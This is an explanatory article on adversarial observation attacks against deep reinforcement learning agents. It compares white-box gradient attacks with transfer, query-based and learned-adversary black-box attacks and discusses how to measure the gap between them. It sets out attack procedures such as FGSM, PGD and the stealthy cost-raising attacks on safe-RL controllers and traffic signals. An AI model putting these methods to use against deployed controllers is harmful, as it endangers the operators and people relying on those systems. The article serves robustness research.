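# How much stronger are white-box attacks than black-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents?

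## What can an attacker know about a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that bring more of them. Most agents that researchers now train this way are neural networks, which play video games from the pixels, steer simulated robots or set traffic lights. An attacker can completely alter a neural network's output by computing and applying a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice. Researchers first demonstrated this well-known weakness in image classifiers. In 2017 several groups demonstrated it in reinforcement learning agents, including Huang, Papernot and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, and Kos and Song in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*.

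Computing such a change is easiest for an attacker who has the agent's weights, the numbers in its network that are set by training. The attacker can use them to calculate exactly how each input affects each output. A white-box attack uses the weights of the agent under attack (the victim), while a black-box attack has to rely on a substitute, such as another agent, recordings of the victim's behaviour, permission to try inputs on the victim, or trial and error. How much weaker the black-box attack is depends on which of these substitutes the attacker uses.

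### The victim and its return

In the Atari game Pong, for example, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, a miss gives the other side a point, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent receives +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost, so its return, the total reward it collects in one episode (here one game), lies between −21 and +21. In the set-up of Huang and colleagues, the network receives the last four frames as grey images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1, and outputs a weight for each joystick action. There are six actions, but Kos and Song checked them by hand and found only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing.

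The rule that turns an observation s into an action is the policy, written π(a|s) for the probability of action a. During the attacks discussed here the victim's policy stays fixed. Many training methods also produce a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. It has two common forms. V(s) estimates the future reward from situation s if the agent carries on with its policy, and Q(s, a) does the same for an agent that first takes action a:

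Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In actor-critic methods, the policy network is called the actor, and a network that estimates V or Q alongside it is called the critic. Some agents have no separate actor. For example, a deep Q-network (DQN) agent estimates Q for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. In actor-critic methods, the critic is not needed after training, so an attacker could well obtain a deployed system's actor without its critic.

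### The observation attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the attack its standard formal shape. At each step t the attacker adds a perturbation δ to what the victim receives:

aₜ ~ π( · | sₜ + δₜ ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | sₜ, aₜ ),  ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε

The victim acts on the perturbed state s + δ, while the environment transitions from the true state s according to its dynamics P. (The agent actually receives an observation of the state, but much of the literature writes s for both.) The attacker can therefore do damage only by changing the action the victim chooses. In Pong, for example, the attacker can paint over the ball but cannot move it. One of the perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed draws a fake ball below the real one, and the paddle misses. Attacks that change the action after the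 victim chooses it, or that change the environment's dynamics, belong to separate families.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to each observation, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure that change. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, under which every input number may change by at most ε. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead caps the ℓ2 norm, which is the length of the perturbation as a whole. The meaning of ε also depends on the scale of the observations. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised observations, whereas *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the raw sensor values, so an ε of 0.05 does not allow the same change in both.

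Ordinary 8-bit images have 256 levels of grey, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Huang and colleagues found that an ε of 0.001 in many cases cut the victim's return by half or more. They also noted that a frame altered this little is identical to the original once it is stored as an 8-bit image. An attacker using such a small perturbation therefore has to alter the frame between the image conversion and the network, because rounding would erase any earlier change.

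### Attacks that use gradients

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2014, takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₛ J(θ, s, y) )

Here θ is the network's weights and J is a loss that grows as the output moves away from a reference answer y. The gradient ∇ₛJ is how fast J rises with each input number, and FGSM moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear function w·s, this is the best possible move. The perturbation δ adds w·δ to the output, and under the ℓ∞ cap this change is largest when each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The change then equals ε times the sum of all |wᵢ|, which can be large with 28,224 inputs even when ε is tiny.

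For a classifier, y is the true label of the image. A Pong frame has no label, so Huang and colleagues assume the victim is competent and treat its highest-weighted action as correct. The loss J is then the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution with all its weight on that action, and the attack pushes the victim away from that action. A DQN chooses the action with the highest Q value, and this choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore replace it with a softmax, which turns the Q values into smooth probabilities, but only when computing the attack.

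Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions and corrects its course on the way:

u₀ = s,  uₖ₊₁ = Π( uₖ + α · sign( ∇ᵤ J(θ, uₖ, y) ) ),  δ = u_K − s

The projection Π clips each number back into the range from s − ε to s + ε. Fan and colleagues, for example, take K = 25 steps of size α = 0.05ε, which can add up to 1.25ε, slightly more than the distance from the centre of the allowed range to its edge. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while PGD needs tens to hundreds, according to the survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN that scored +21 in every one of 50 test games of Pong. When they attacked it with ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, it scored −21, the lowest possible score, in every game.

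FGSM and PGD in this form suit a choice among a few actions. For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint torques, Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference attack (MAD). It looks for the perturbed observation ŝ, within the budget, at which the policy's action distribution differs most from the one at s, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of difference. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean π(s) and fixed covariance Σ, the attacker maximises

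( π(ŝ) − π(s) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( π(ŝ) − π(s) )

which is the squared distance between the two mean actions, counted in units of the policy's own randomness. There is a practical catch. At ŝ = s this quantity is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so plain gradient ascent from the true observation never gets going. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the search steps.

None of these three attacks measures harm. They measure disagreement with what the victim would have done, and the two can come apart. In Pong, an attack that moves the victim from one "up" action to its duplicate has succeeded by its own standard and costs the victim nothing. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, had already made the general point: lowering the probability of the best action need not raise that of the worst. They define the worst action as the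 one with the lowest Q value and aim the perturbation at it. For continuous actions the attack follows the critic downhill:

uₖ₊₁ = Π( uₖ − η · ∇ᵤ Q(s, π(uₖ)) )

with η as the step size. The first argument of Q stays at the true s, since the environment moves on from there. Pattanaik and colleagues had evaluated Q at the perturbed observation; Zhang and colleagues corrected this and found the corrected form more successful.

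An attack of this kind depends on how good its critic is, and the critic from training can be unsuitable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, learns V and not Q, and V(ŝ) is the value of being in ŝ, which is not what the attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent that controls Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, at ε = 0.05. Its average return was 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under the critic attack and 4,469 under MAD. When the attacker trained a new critic on the victim's episodes, a method called Robust Sarsa, the return fell to 914. All of these attackers had the actor's weights. The strength of a white-box attack therefore depends on more than access to the weights, and a black-box result that beats a weak white-box attack proves little.

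An attacker can also use a critic to choose when to attack. Kos and Song perturbed Pong frames only when the victim's value estimate was high, meaning the victim was close to scoring. This perturbed about 120 frames per game and did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 per game.

### What an attacker without the weights may hold

An attacker without the victim's weights may still know a good deal about it. Huang and colleagues tested two different attackers that both count as black-box. The first knows the training environment, the training algorithm and its settings, and the network architecture. Apart from the weights, it lacks only the random numbers from which the victim's training started. The second does not know the algorithm or its settings either. Both use a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate model, computes a perturbation against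 it, and applies that perturbation to the victim. This threat model is still in use. He and colleagues give their black-box attacker no information about the policy but let it use the unattacked environment, where it might, for instance, train a DQN as a surrogate for a PPO victim.

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered it unrealistic for an attacker to have free access to the environment, so they studied attackers without it. Their example is a vehicle that sends its camera feed by radio to a server, which sends driving commands back over a separate channel. An eavesdropper may catch some of these signals and miss others. In Pong, an eavesdropper who misses the rewards does not know which side is winning. From observations alone, the attacker can train a network to predict the next frame. Observations and rewards are enough to train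 one that estimates value, and observations and actions are enough to train one that imitates the victim. The attacker then uses the gradients of such a network in place of the victim's.

Other attackers choose inputs and run the victim on them. Each such evaluation is called a query. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use queries to estimate the gradient, moving each input number slightly up and down and recording how the output changes. A full stack of Pong frames would take 56,448 queries per step, which is why they are interested in sampling. Finally, a learned adversary is a reinforcement learning agent that is rewarded for reducing the victim's reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treat the victim as part of the environment, so the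 attacker doesn't need its gradients, only many episodes in which to try perturbations and observe the rewards.

The table sets out what the basic form of each attack requires. "No" means that the attacker can do without the item.

| What the attacker may hold | White-box gradient attack | Transfer attack | Imitation attack | Query-based attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor weights | Yes | No | No | No | No |
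| Victim's critic | Only for critic-based attacks | No | No | No | No |
| Architecture | Yes, comes with the weights | In some studies | No | No | No |
| Training algorithm | No | In some studies | No | No | No |
| Training environment | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, with the victim in it |
| Recorded observations and actions | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rewards | No | Yes, to train the surrogate | No | No | Yes |
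| Queries | Unlimited, on a private copy | No | In some studies | Yes, during the attack | Yes, during training |
| Live episodes with the victim before the attack | No | No | No, if recordings exist | No | Yes, many |

Several attacks do not fit into a single column. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a learned adversary access to the victim's weights. The adversary also observes states, actions and rewards, but it does not know the environment's dynamics, which He and colleagues count as part of white-box knowledge. Fan and colleagues' attacker uses 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and makes no queries, but it also trains in a matching environment, where it receives the task's rewards. Researchers disagree on which of these settings to call "black-box".

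Attacks marked "Queries: yes" also differ in what the queries return and when they are made. Xiao and colleagues' imitation attack records the victim's Q values for all actions, which reveal much more than the single action a bystander would see. In Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), *SEBA*, the attacker queries an image-based victim and collects rewards over live episodes while training its own critic and a perturbation generator, but it needs no further queries once the attack begins. *SEBA* therefore counts the victim queries made in preparation separately from those made at each step of the attack. This distinction matters for an attacker who can rehearse on a bought copy of a robot but must later act in real time.

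Nearly every study assumes without comment that the attacker reads the victim's full observation before altering it, so the table omits this item. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) does not make this assumption. The victim sets the lights at a four-way junction using 16 numbers, the queue lengths and waiting times on eight lanes. The attacker, on one approach, sees only the four numbers for that approach and the signal phase the controller picks, and can only add phantom cars to its own queues. A model trained to imitate the controller from this partial view predicts its choice 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the full observation.

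### Why the list is longer than for an image classifier

Apart from the weights, there is less for an attacker to learn about an image classifier than about a reinforcement learning agent. The classifier was trained on a fixed collection of labelled pictures, and if that collection is private, the attacker can usually download a similar one. The attacker then trains a surrogate on it, perhaps querying the victim classifier to improve the labels.

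Unlike a classifier, a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, because what it observes next depends on what it has just done. A Pong agent that stays near the bottom of the screen early in training will learn from different frames than one that stays in the middle. Huang and colleagues point out that the algorithm, and even the random starting weights, therefore shape the data, so two agents trained on the same task could end up with quite different internal features. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot approximate the source of the data without either the environment or all three signals that pass between the environment and the agent (observations, actions and rewards). "Similar data", which is a single item for a classifier, therefore has to be divided into environment, algorithm, recordings, rewards and live episodes, and an attacker may have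 any of these without the rest.

How much this protects a victim depends on the task. Most of the published measurements come from Atari games and the standard simulated robots. These environments are free to download, so the transfer attacker starts with nearly everything the victim's developers had. To attack a company's own robot in its own warehouse, the attacker would first have to build a simulator that matches the task. The assumption that such a simulator is available is easy to overlook in a threat model in which the attacker otherwise has very little.

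## How should the gap be measured?

Suppose two attackers alter the observations of the same victim, in the same environment and with the same budget ε, but only one has the victim's weights. Running enough test episodes gives the victim's average return without an attack (J0), under the white-box attack (JW) and under the black-box attack (JB). There are several sensible ways to express how far the black-box attack falls short, and they can leave very different impressions.

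### Three measures and an invented example

The absolute gap is the return that the victim keeps because the attacker lacks its weights:

JB − JW

The gap is in the game's own points, which makes it hard to compare across games. A gap of 20 is nearly half the scale in Pong but negligible in RoadRunner, another Atari game, where Sun and colleagues' DQN agent averages 46,278 points.

The retained share is the black-box return drop divided by the white-box return drop:

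(J0 − JB) / (J0 − JW)

The measure is 0 if the black-box attack does no damage, 1 if it does as much as the white-box attack, and above 1 if it does more. Adding a constant to every return, or multiplying every return by the same positive factor, leaves the measure unchanged. Adding a constant does change the simple ratio JB/JW, which is also meaningless in Pong, where returns can be negative.

The budget ratio compares the size of the perturbations instead of the damage. Choose a return drop D, and let εW(D) and εB(D) be the smallest budgets at which the white-box and black-box attacks cause it. The ratio is then

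εB(D) / εW(D)

A ratio of 3 means that the attacker without the weights has to be allowed changes three times as large.

In this invented example, an agent collects 1,000 points per episode without an attack. At ε = 0.01, the white-box attack reduces its return to 20 points and the black-box attack reduces it to 80. The agent keeps four times as much return when the attacker lacks the weights, which suggests that hiding them gives solid protection. But the black-box attack still does 94% of the white-box attack's damage (a retained share of 920/980), which suggests almost no protection. The absolute gap is 60 points, or 6% of the agent's original return. If the black-box attack needs ε = 0.02 to reduce the return to 20 points, the budget ratio is 2.

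All four figures are correct, and which one matters depends on who is using it. To the agent's owner, a score of 80 out of 1,000 is probably as much of a failure as 20, so the retained share is the better guide. An attacker who has to stay below a detector's threshold will care more about the factor of 2. Real results can look similar. In Breakout tests by He and colleagues, their strongest black-box attack left a DQN agent with 4.3 times as much return as the white-box version of the attack did, but still retained 94% of the white-box version's drop in return.

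### Why one budget is not enough

The 94% also depends on the budget. Suppose the invented agent cannot score below 0, and the black-box attack always needs exactly twice the white-box budget to do the same damage. The returns might then be as follows (these numbers are also invented).

| Budget ε | White-box return | Black-box return | Absolute gap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 200 | 500 | 300 | 63% |
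| 0.005 | 80 | 200 | 120 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 94% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The gap shrinks from 300 points to zero, even though the attacker without the weights lacks the same information in every row. This is a floor effect. Once both attacks push the score to the game's minimum, their returns are equal no matter how much knowing the weights helps. Someone who tested only ε = 0.04 would wrongly conclude that the weights are useless to an attacker.

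Attacks easily drive Pong scores to the minimum of −21. Ten steps of PGD had already done this to the DQN agent of Zhang and colleagues at ε = 1/255. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested the same agent at larger budgets, and it scored −21 at 3/255 and −20.85 at 5/255. A better attack could hardly have lowered these scores further. Sun and colleagues attacked their own DQN agent at ε = 0.0002, almost 20 times less than 1/255, and the scores under white-box attacks covered most of the range. The agent scored 15 under MAD, 14 under an attack that aims for the action with the lowest Q value, −10 under FGSM, and −21 under their learned adversary, which uses the agent's weights.

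This spread carries over to the retained share. A black-box attack that left this agent with a score of 0, a drop of 21 points, would have a retained share of 50% measured against the learned adversary, 68% against FGSM and 350% against MAD. To find out how much the weights help a competent attacker, researchers should compare against the strongest white-box attack available. Running one method with and without the weights measures only how much that method gains from exact gradients.

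A budget can also be too small. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a Pong agent of their own with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. Under PGD, it still scored a perfect 21 at 1/255 and 3/255, but scored −17.85 at 5/255. With PGD as the white-box attack, the retained share is undefined at the two smaller budgets because its denominator is zero. The informative budgets lie below 1/255 for the DQN agent and above 3/255 for the A3C agent, so no single ε suits both, even within one game. Plotting return over a range of budgets avoids this problem.

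The budget ratio requires such curves anyway. If the black-box attack doesn't cause the drop D at any tested budget, the data give only a lower bound on the ratio. Return also may not fall steadily as the budget grows. One of Oikarinen and colleagues' hardened agents, playing the road-crossing game Freeway, scored 33.2 without an attack, 33.35 at a budget of 1/255, 33.4 at 3/255 and 29.1 at 5/255. The early rise is within sampling error, but they point out that such rises can be real, because PGD only tries to change the victim's action, and the new action may be better. A given return drop can then occur at several separate budgets, which is why the definition above takes the smallest.

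### Subtracting what noise would do

Adding random noise to an observation requires no knowledge of the agent, and it lowers the return. The drop in return that noise causes at the same budget as the attack is the noise baseline. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) found that their own black-box attacks barely beat random noise, and they argued in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* that every attack on such agents should be compared with this baseline.

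The noise baseline varies a lot between tasks. On Atari games, where Sun and colleagues used tiny budgets, noise left the DQN agent's Pong score at 21 and lowered an actor-critic agent's Breakout score only from 356 to 355. On simulated robots, where they used larger budgets, noise cut the average return by about a third, from 4,472 to 3,007 for Walker and from 3,167 to 2,101 for Hopper.

With JN as the return under noise, subtracting the baseline from both return drops turns the retained share into

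(JN − JB) / (JN − JW)

Suppose that noise at ε = 0.01 leaves the invented agent with 200 points. Noise alone then causes a drop of 800 points, which is 82% of the white-box attack's 980, so the black-box attack's 94% looks less impressive. Subtracting the noise drop from both attacks' drops gives a corrected share of 120/180, or 67%. The absolute gap is still 60 points, because the noise term cancels, but it can now be compared with the 180 points that the white-box attacker's knowledge, including the weights, adds over noise. The attacker without the weights misses a third of them. If noise needs ε = 0.04 to bring the agent down to 20 points, its budget ratio is 4, compared with 2 for the black-box attack.

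The correction can make the result unstable when the white-box attack is hardly better than noise. On Walker, the agent scored 2,869 points under MAD, only 138 fewer than under noise. Sun and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each, and their standard deviations imply a standard error of about 247 points for the difference, so the data do not show that MAD beat noise. Dividing by those 138 points would give an almost arbitrary percentage. It is then better to report the three returns with their errors, or to find a stronger white-box attack.

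The noise also has to match the attack in size. Sun and colleagues use noise that changes every input number by the full ε, as FGSM does, but with a random sign for each. A common alternative draws each change uniformly between −ε and ε. This noise stays within the same limit, but its ℓ2 length is typically only 58% as great, so it is an easier baseline for the attack to beat. Fan and colleagues test both kinds of noise.

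### Why counting changed actions is not enough

Counting how often an attack changes the victim's action is a poor substitute for measuring returns, because it treats all actions as equally important. The count needs only recorded observations and resembles the error rate of an image classifier. But Oikarinen and colleagues note that a single changed action early in an episode can put the agent on a completely different path. Many other changes may do little harm. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) did as much damage by attacking at a quarter of the time steps, chosen for their importance, as by attacking at every step.

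The number of actions an attack can change is only loosely tied to how far the agent's score falls. For some steps, researchers can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the agent's action. Oikarinen and colleagues ran a pessimistic test in which, at every step, the agent takes the action it rates lowest among those they could not rule out. One of their hardened Pong agents had such a proof for 75.5% of steps at ε = 1/255 and still scored a perfect 21. A RoadRunner agent hardened by an earlier method had a proof for 60.2% of steps, and its score fell from 45,870 to 0. The test may include actions that no real perturbation could produce.

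Sun and colleagues also proved that the attack that changes the victim's policy most is not always the most harmful. Their example has two decisions. At the first, the victim can leave with a middling reward or continue to a second decision, which normally leads to a higher reward. The attacker can spoil the second decision enough to make continuing worse than leaving. The best attack therefore encourages the victim to continue, as it already prefers to do, and then spoils the second decision. An attack that opposes the victim's preference at both decisions pushes it to leave at the first, which protects it from the larger loss.

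A black-box attack could therefore change as many actions as the white-box attack and still do much less damage, or the reverse. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, Zhao and colleagues found that their FGSM and PGD perturbations changed the victim's actions more often than noise of the same size, but lowered its score hardly any further.

### Agents trained to stay safe

When an agent has a second objective, an attack can do damage that the return does not reflect. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, for instance one unit for every step spent speeding, and trains the agent to maximize reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an attack's effectiveness as the increase in cost. It calls an attack stealthy if the reward does not fall, since a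 sudden loss of reward might alert the operator.

The two quantities can easily move in opposite directions. Any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must break the limit, because otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. An attacker can exploit this by steering the victim towards more reward. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast but incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. Their reward-maximising attack raised the car's average return from 561 to 625, which would count as helping the victim if return were the only measure, but it also raised the cost from 0.16 to 184. In the same experiments, MAD lowered the reward but largely failed to raise the cost, possibly because the disrupted agents stayed away from the risky regions. On one task it raised the cost less than random noise did.

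For these agents, then, the retained share should use average costs. With C0, CW and CB as the costs under no attack, the white-box attack and the black-box attack, it becomes

(CB − C0) / (CW − C0)

With cost, saturation happens at the top of the scale. If an episode lasts at most 300 steps and each step can add at most 1 to the cost, no attack can raise the total above 300.

Total cost can also understate an attack's strength. It is the average cost per step multiplied by the number of steps, so an attack that crashes the victim early leaves less time for cost to accumulate. Fan and colleagues observed this with a simulated drone that is supposed to circle inside a safe region. As they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step under their attack rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The average total cost at ε = 0.01 was 27.18. At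 0.264 per step, an episode that ends before step 103 has a lower total than that, even though the drone was breaking the rule almost three times as often. The problem is worse in their driving simulator, where only speeding counts as cost, so a collision ends the episode without adding any.

Fan and colleagues therefore report the cost per step and how often episodes end early alongside the total. For a real robot on an indoor track, they instead count every step remaining after the robot leaves the track as a violation. A robot that leaves after 90 of 300 steps has a cost of at least 70%, however well it drove until then. This puts speeding and leaving the track on one scale, but the researchers chose the relative weight of each, so they also list the number of exits separately.

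## How much damage is lost when the attack is computed on a separately trained agent?

In a transfer attack, the attacker does most of the work before the victim is involved, by training a surrogate agent in a copy of the environment until it plays well. Once the victim's episode begins, an FGSM transfer attack repeats four steps.

1. The attacker reads the observation s on its way to the victim.
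2. The attacker feeds s to the surrogate and notes the action y that the surrogate rates highest.
3. The attacker computes δ = ε · sign( ∇ₛ J(θ′, s, y) ), where θ′ is the surrogate's weights.
4. The victim receives s + δ and acts on it, and the environment produces the next observation.

The attacker uses the white-box formula with the surrogate's parameters θ′ in place of the victim's θ. But the surrogate never controls the game, which creates difficulties that a white-box attacker does not have. In some frames the surrogate would choose a different action from the victim, so the perturbation pushes the victim away from an action it was not going to take. The victim's mistakes also lead to situations that may have been rare in the surrogate's training, where its gradients may be of little use. Other attacks transfer in the same way. For example, a learned adversary can be trained against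 the surrogate and then used against the victim.

### The first measurements

Huang and colleagues were the first to measure how much return a victim keeps when the attack is computed on a separately trained agent. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random weights and kept at most three of the best. They then attacked each victim with FGSM perturbations computed on its own weights, on another agent trained with the same algorithm, and on an agent trained with a different algorithm. They tried every pairing and averaged each result over ten episodes.

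The attack did the most damage when computed with the victim's own weights, less with a surrogate trained by the same algorithm, and least with a surrogate trained by a different one. Perturbations from a different algorithm still cut the return substantially in most games, especially at larger budgets. Huang and colleagues published these results only as curves, and each point is noisy because it is based on ten episodes, so the order is reliable but the share of damage a surrogate retains can't be safely estimated. For Seaquest with A3C, only one agent was good enough to keep, so there was no second one to serve as a same-algorithm surrogate.

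The exception was the ℓ1 norm, which caps the sum of all the changes. For most games and algorithms, ℓ1 perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those computed on the victim itself. An ℓ1 attacker changes only the few inputs with the steepest gradients and moves each of them as far as it will go. At ε = 0.001 the cap is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 pixel values from black to white.

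There are two plausible reasons for the agreement, and the curves are not enough to tell them apart. One of these perturbations drew a fake ball in Pong, which would probably mislead any agent that follows the ball, whatever its weights. ℓ1 attacks also did more damage at a given ε than attacks under the other two norms, so part of the agreement could be a floor effect.

### Nine attacks on the same victims

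He and colleagues go beyond the early curves by tabulating returns for nine attacks on the same victims, with and without access to the victims' weights. The victims are DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents with the same network layout as in Huang and colleagues' work. The surrogates use other algorithms (A2C, ACER and ACKTR, all relatives of A3C) and other architectures. Perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5, and each reported return is an average over ten runs.

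Three of the nine attacks show the range. FGSM is the simplest. PA-AD, the learned adversary of Sun and colleagues, uses the weights of the network it attacks, which here is the surrogate. AAT, He and colleagues' own method, is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It takes recent observations, actions and perturbations as input and outputs the next perturbation. They trained it on 40,000 recorded episodes in which FGSM, three other attacks and random noise disrupted an agent, and the training favours the perturbations that did the most harm. In the black-box version, all 40,000 episodes come from surrogates.

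On Breakout, where the DQN victim scores 355.83 without an attack, the results were as follows.

| Attack on the DQN victim | Return, white-box | Return, transferred | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.30 | 118.32 | 74% |
| PA-AD | 46.35 | 98.48 | 83% |
| AAT | 6.56 | 28.32 | 94% |

FGSM did more damage than PA-AD when the attacker had the victim's weights but less when it didn't, so the best white-box attack is not necessarily the best black-box attack. The strongest white-box attack on this victim was TSGE, which left it with 6.42 points. When computed on a separately trained agent, FGSM did 68% as much damage as white-box TSGE, PA-AD 74% and AAT 94%.

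The shares were similar for the other three victims on Breakout, but they vary greatly across games. The next table gives the lowest and highest retained share among the four victims. Each transferred attack is compared with its own white-box version.

| Game | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 74–77% | 79–91% | 94–97% |
| Chopper Command | 45–49% | 78–96% | 94–95% |
| Pong | 2–4% | 74–118% | 90–98% |

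On Pong, FGSM lost almost all of its effect when it was computed on a surrogate agent. Using the DQN agent's own weights, it lowered that agent's score from 19.83 to −20.31, close to the minimum of −21. Computed on the surrogate, it lowered the DQN agent's score only to 18.38 and the A3C agent's from a perfect 21 to 20.25. He et al. do not report the effect of random noise of the same size, so it is unclear whether transferred FGSM did more damage than noise on this game.

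Some of the contrast between Pong and Breakout may come from the scoring. A Pong agent with an average score of 18.38 concedes fewer than three points while winning 21, so an occasional missed ball lowers its score only slightly. In Breakout, five missed balls end the game, however many bricks are left. An attack that causes only occasional misses would therefore look weak in Pong and strong in Breakout, even if it misled the agent equally often in both.

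The PA-AD shares above 100% come from the TRPO and PPO victims on Pong. The white-box version lowered the TRPO agent's score to −9.98, and the transferred version lowered it further, to −13.86. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and train a surrogate, so this result suggests that the white-box run was weak, not that having less information helps. AAT's shares are more informative on Pong because its white-box version lowered every victim's score to −19.87 or below.

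A mediocre attack can also keep a high share of its damage. On Breakout, AdvRL-GAN kept 97% of its damage to the DQN victim, a larger share than AAT kept, but it left the victim with 40.60 points, while AAT left it with 28.32.

He and colleagues tested three more games. On Seaquest, black-box attacks on the DQN victim retained 88% of the white-box damage for FGSM, 93% for PA-AD and 97% for AAT. For the other Seaquest victims and nearly all results on Qbert and Space Invaders, the main comparison lists the same average return for white-box and black-box attacks, to the second decimal. These are probably copying errors, since a separate table gives different black-box returns for AAT in the same games. That table implies that AAT retained 97% of its damage to the DQN victim on Qbert and 95% on Space Invaders.

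For simulated robots, transferred FGSM was much weaker than white-box FGSM, especially on the Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker tasks. Transferred AAT was also weaker than white-box AAT. On Walker, an agent trained with D4PG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, scored 61 points under white-box AAT and 128 under transferred AAT. An A3C agent scored 20 and 108, respectively. The table with these numbers omits the returns without an attack, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the damage remained after transfer.

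### Does the choice of surrogate matter?

He and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate hardly matters for AAT. They trained it for Pong and Qbert on three sets of 40,000 episodes each: one from an A2C surrogate, one split equally between A2C and ACER, and one with 15,000 episodes each from A2C and ACER and 10,000 from ACKTR. All three versions ended up about equally damaging, though those trained on several surrogates took longer to reach that level. Because every set contains A2C episodes, the test shows that adding other surrogates made little difference to the final damage, but not that an attacker could have replaced A2C with ACKTR without weakening the attack.

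Elsewhere the choice matters a great deal. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran transfer attacks among four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a compressed model of the world and use its predictions to choose actions. All four share a general design but learn their compressed representations in different ways. The agents were given images of Reacher Easy, a task in which a simulated two-joint arm must touch a target.

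Perturbations were computed on each surrogate with an iterated form of FGSM at budgets of up to 0.16, and the victims' scores were averaged over all budgets. Perturbations from a variant called Dreamer-InfoNCE caused an average shortfall of 76–77% from the maximum score of 1,000 in each of the other three agents, while those from the original Dreamer caused a shortfall of 55–56%. The choice of surrogate therefore changed the shortfall by about 20 percentage points, compared with about one point for the choice of victim.

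These figures slightly overstate the damage, because they include any shortfall from 1,000 that an agent had without an attack. The transfer experiment also leaves out the white-box result for each agent on this task, so the share of damage lost in transfer can't be calculated. The same team's white-box attacks on ten control tasks caused broadly similar shortfalls, which hints that the loss was modest, but this is weak evidence because the transfer test covered only one of those tasks.

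### Transfer can be one-sided

Attacks may transfer well from one agent to another but poorly in the reverse direction. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, found an extreme case with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They searched for small displacements along a controller's normal path that would make the robot fall, then started other controllers from the same displaced states. Of the states that brought down a PPO controller, 98% also brought down an A2C controller, but only 13% of the states found on A2C brought down PPO. States found on a TRPO controller brought down A2C in 97% of cases and PPO in 23%.

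The most likely explanation is that the PPO controller was harder to knock over. Random displacements made it fall 0.41% of the time, compared with 1.29% for A2C, so a state that makes PPO fall is probably a bad one for any controller. However, Xiong and colleagues moved the robot itself rather than altering its observations. Some of the resulting states may be impossible to recover from, and these transfer perfectly whatever networks the controllers use. They also counted falls rather than lost return. For both reasons, their percentages don't show how much of an observation attack's damage remains when it is computed on a separately trained agent.

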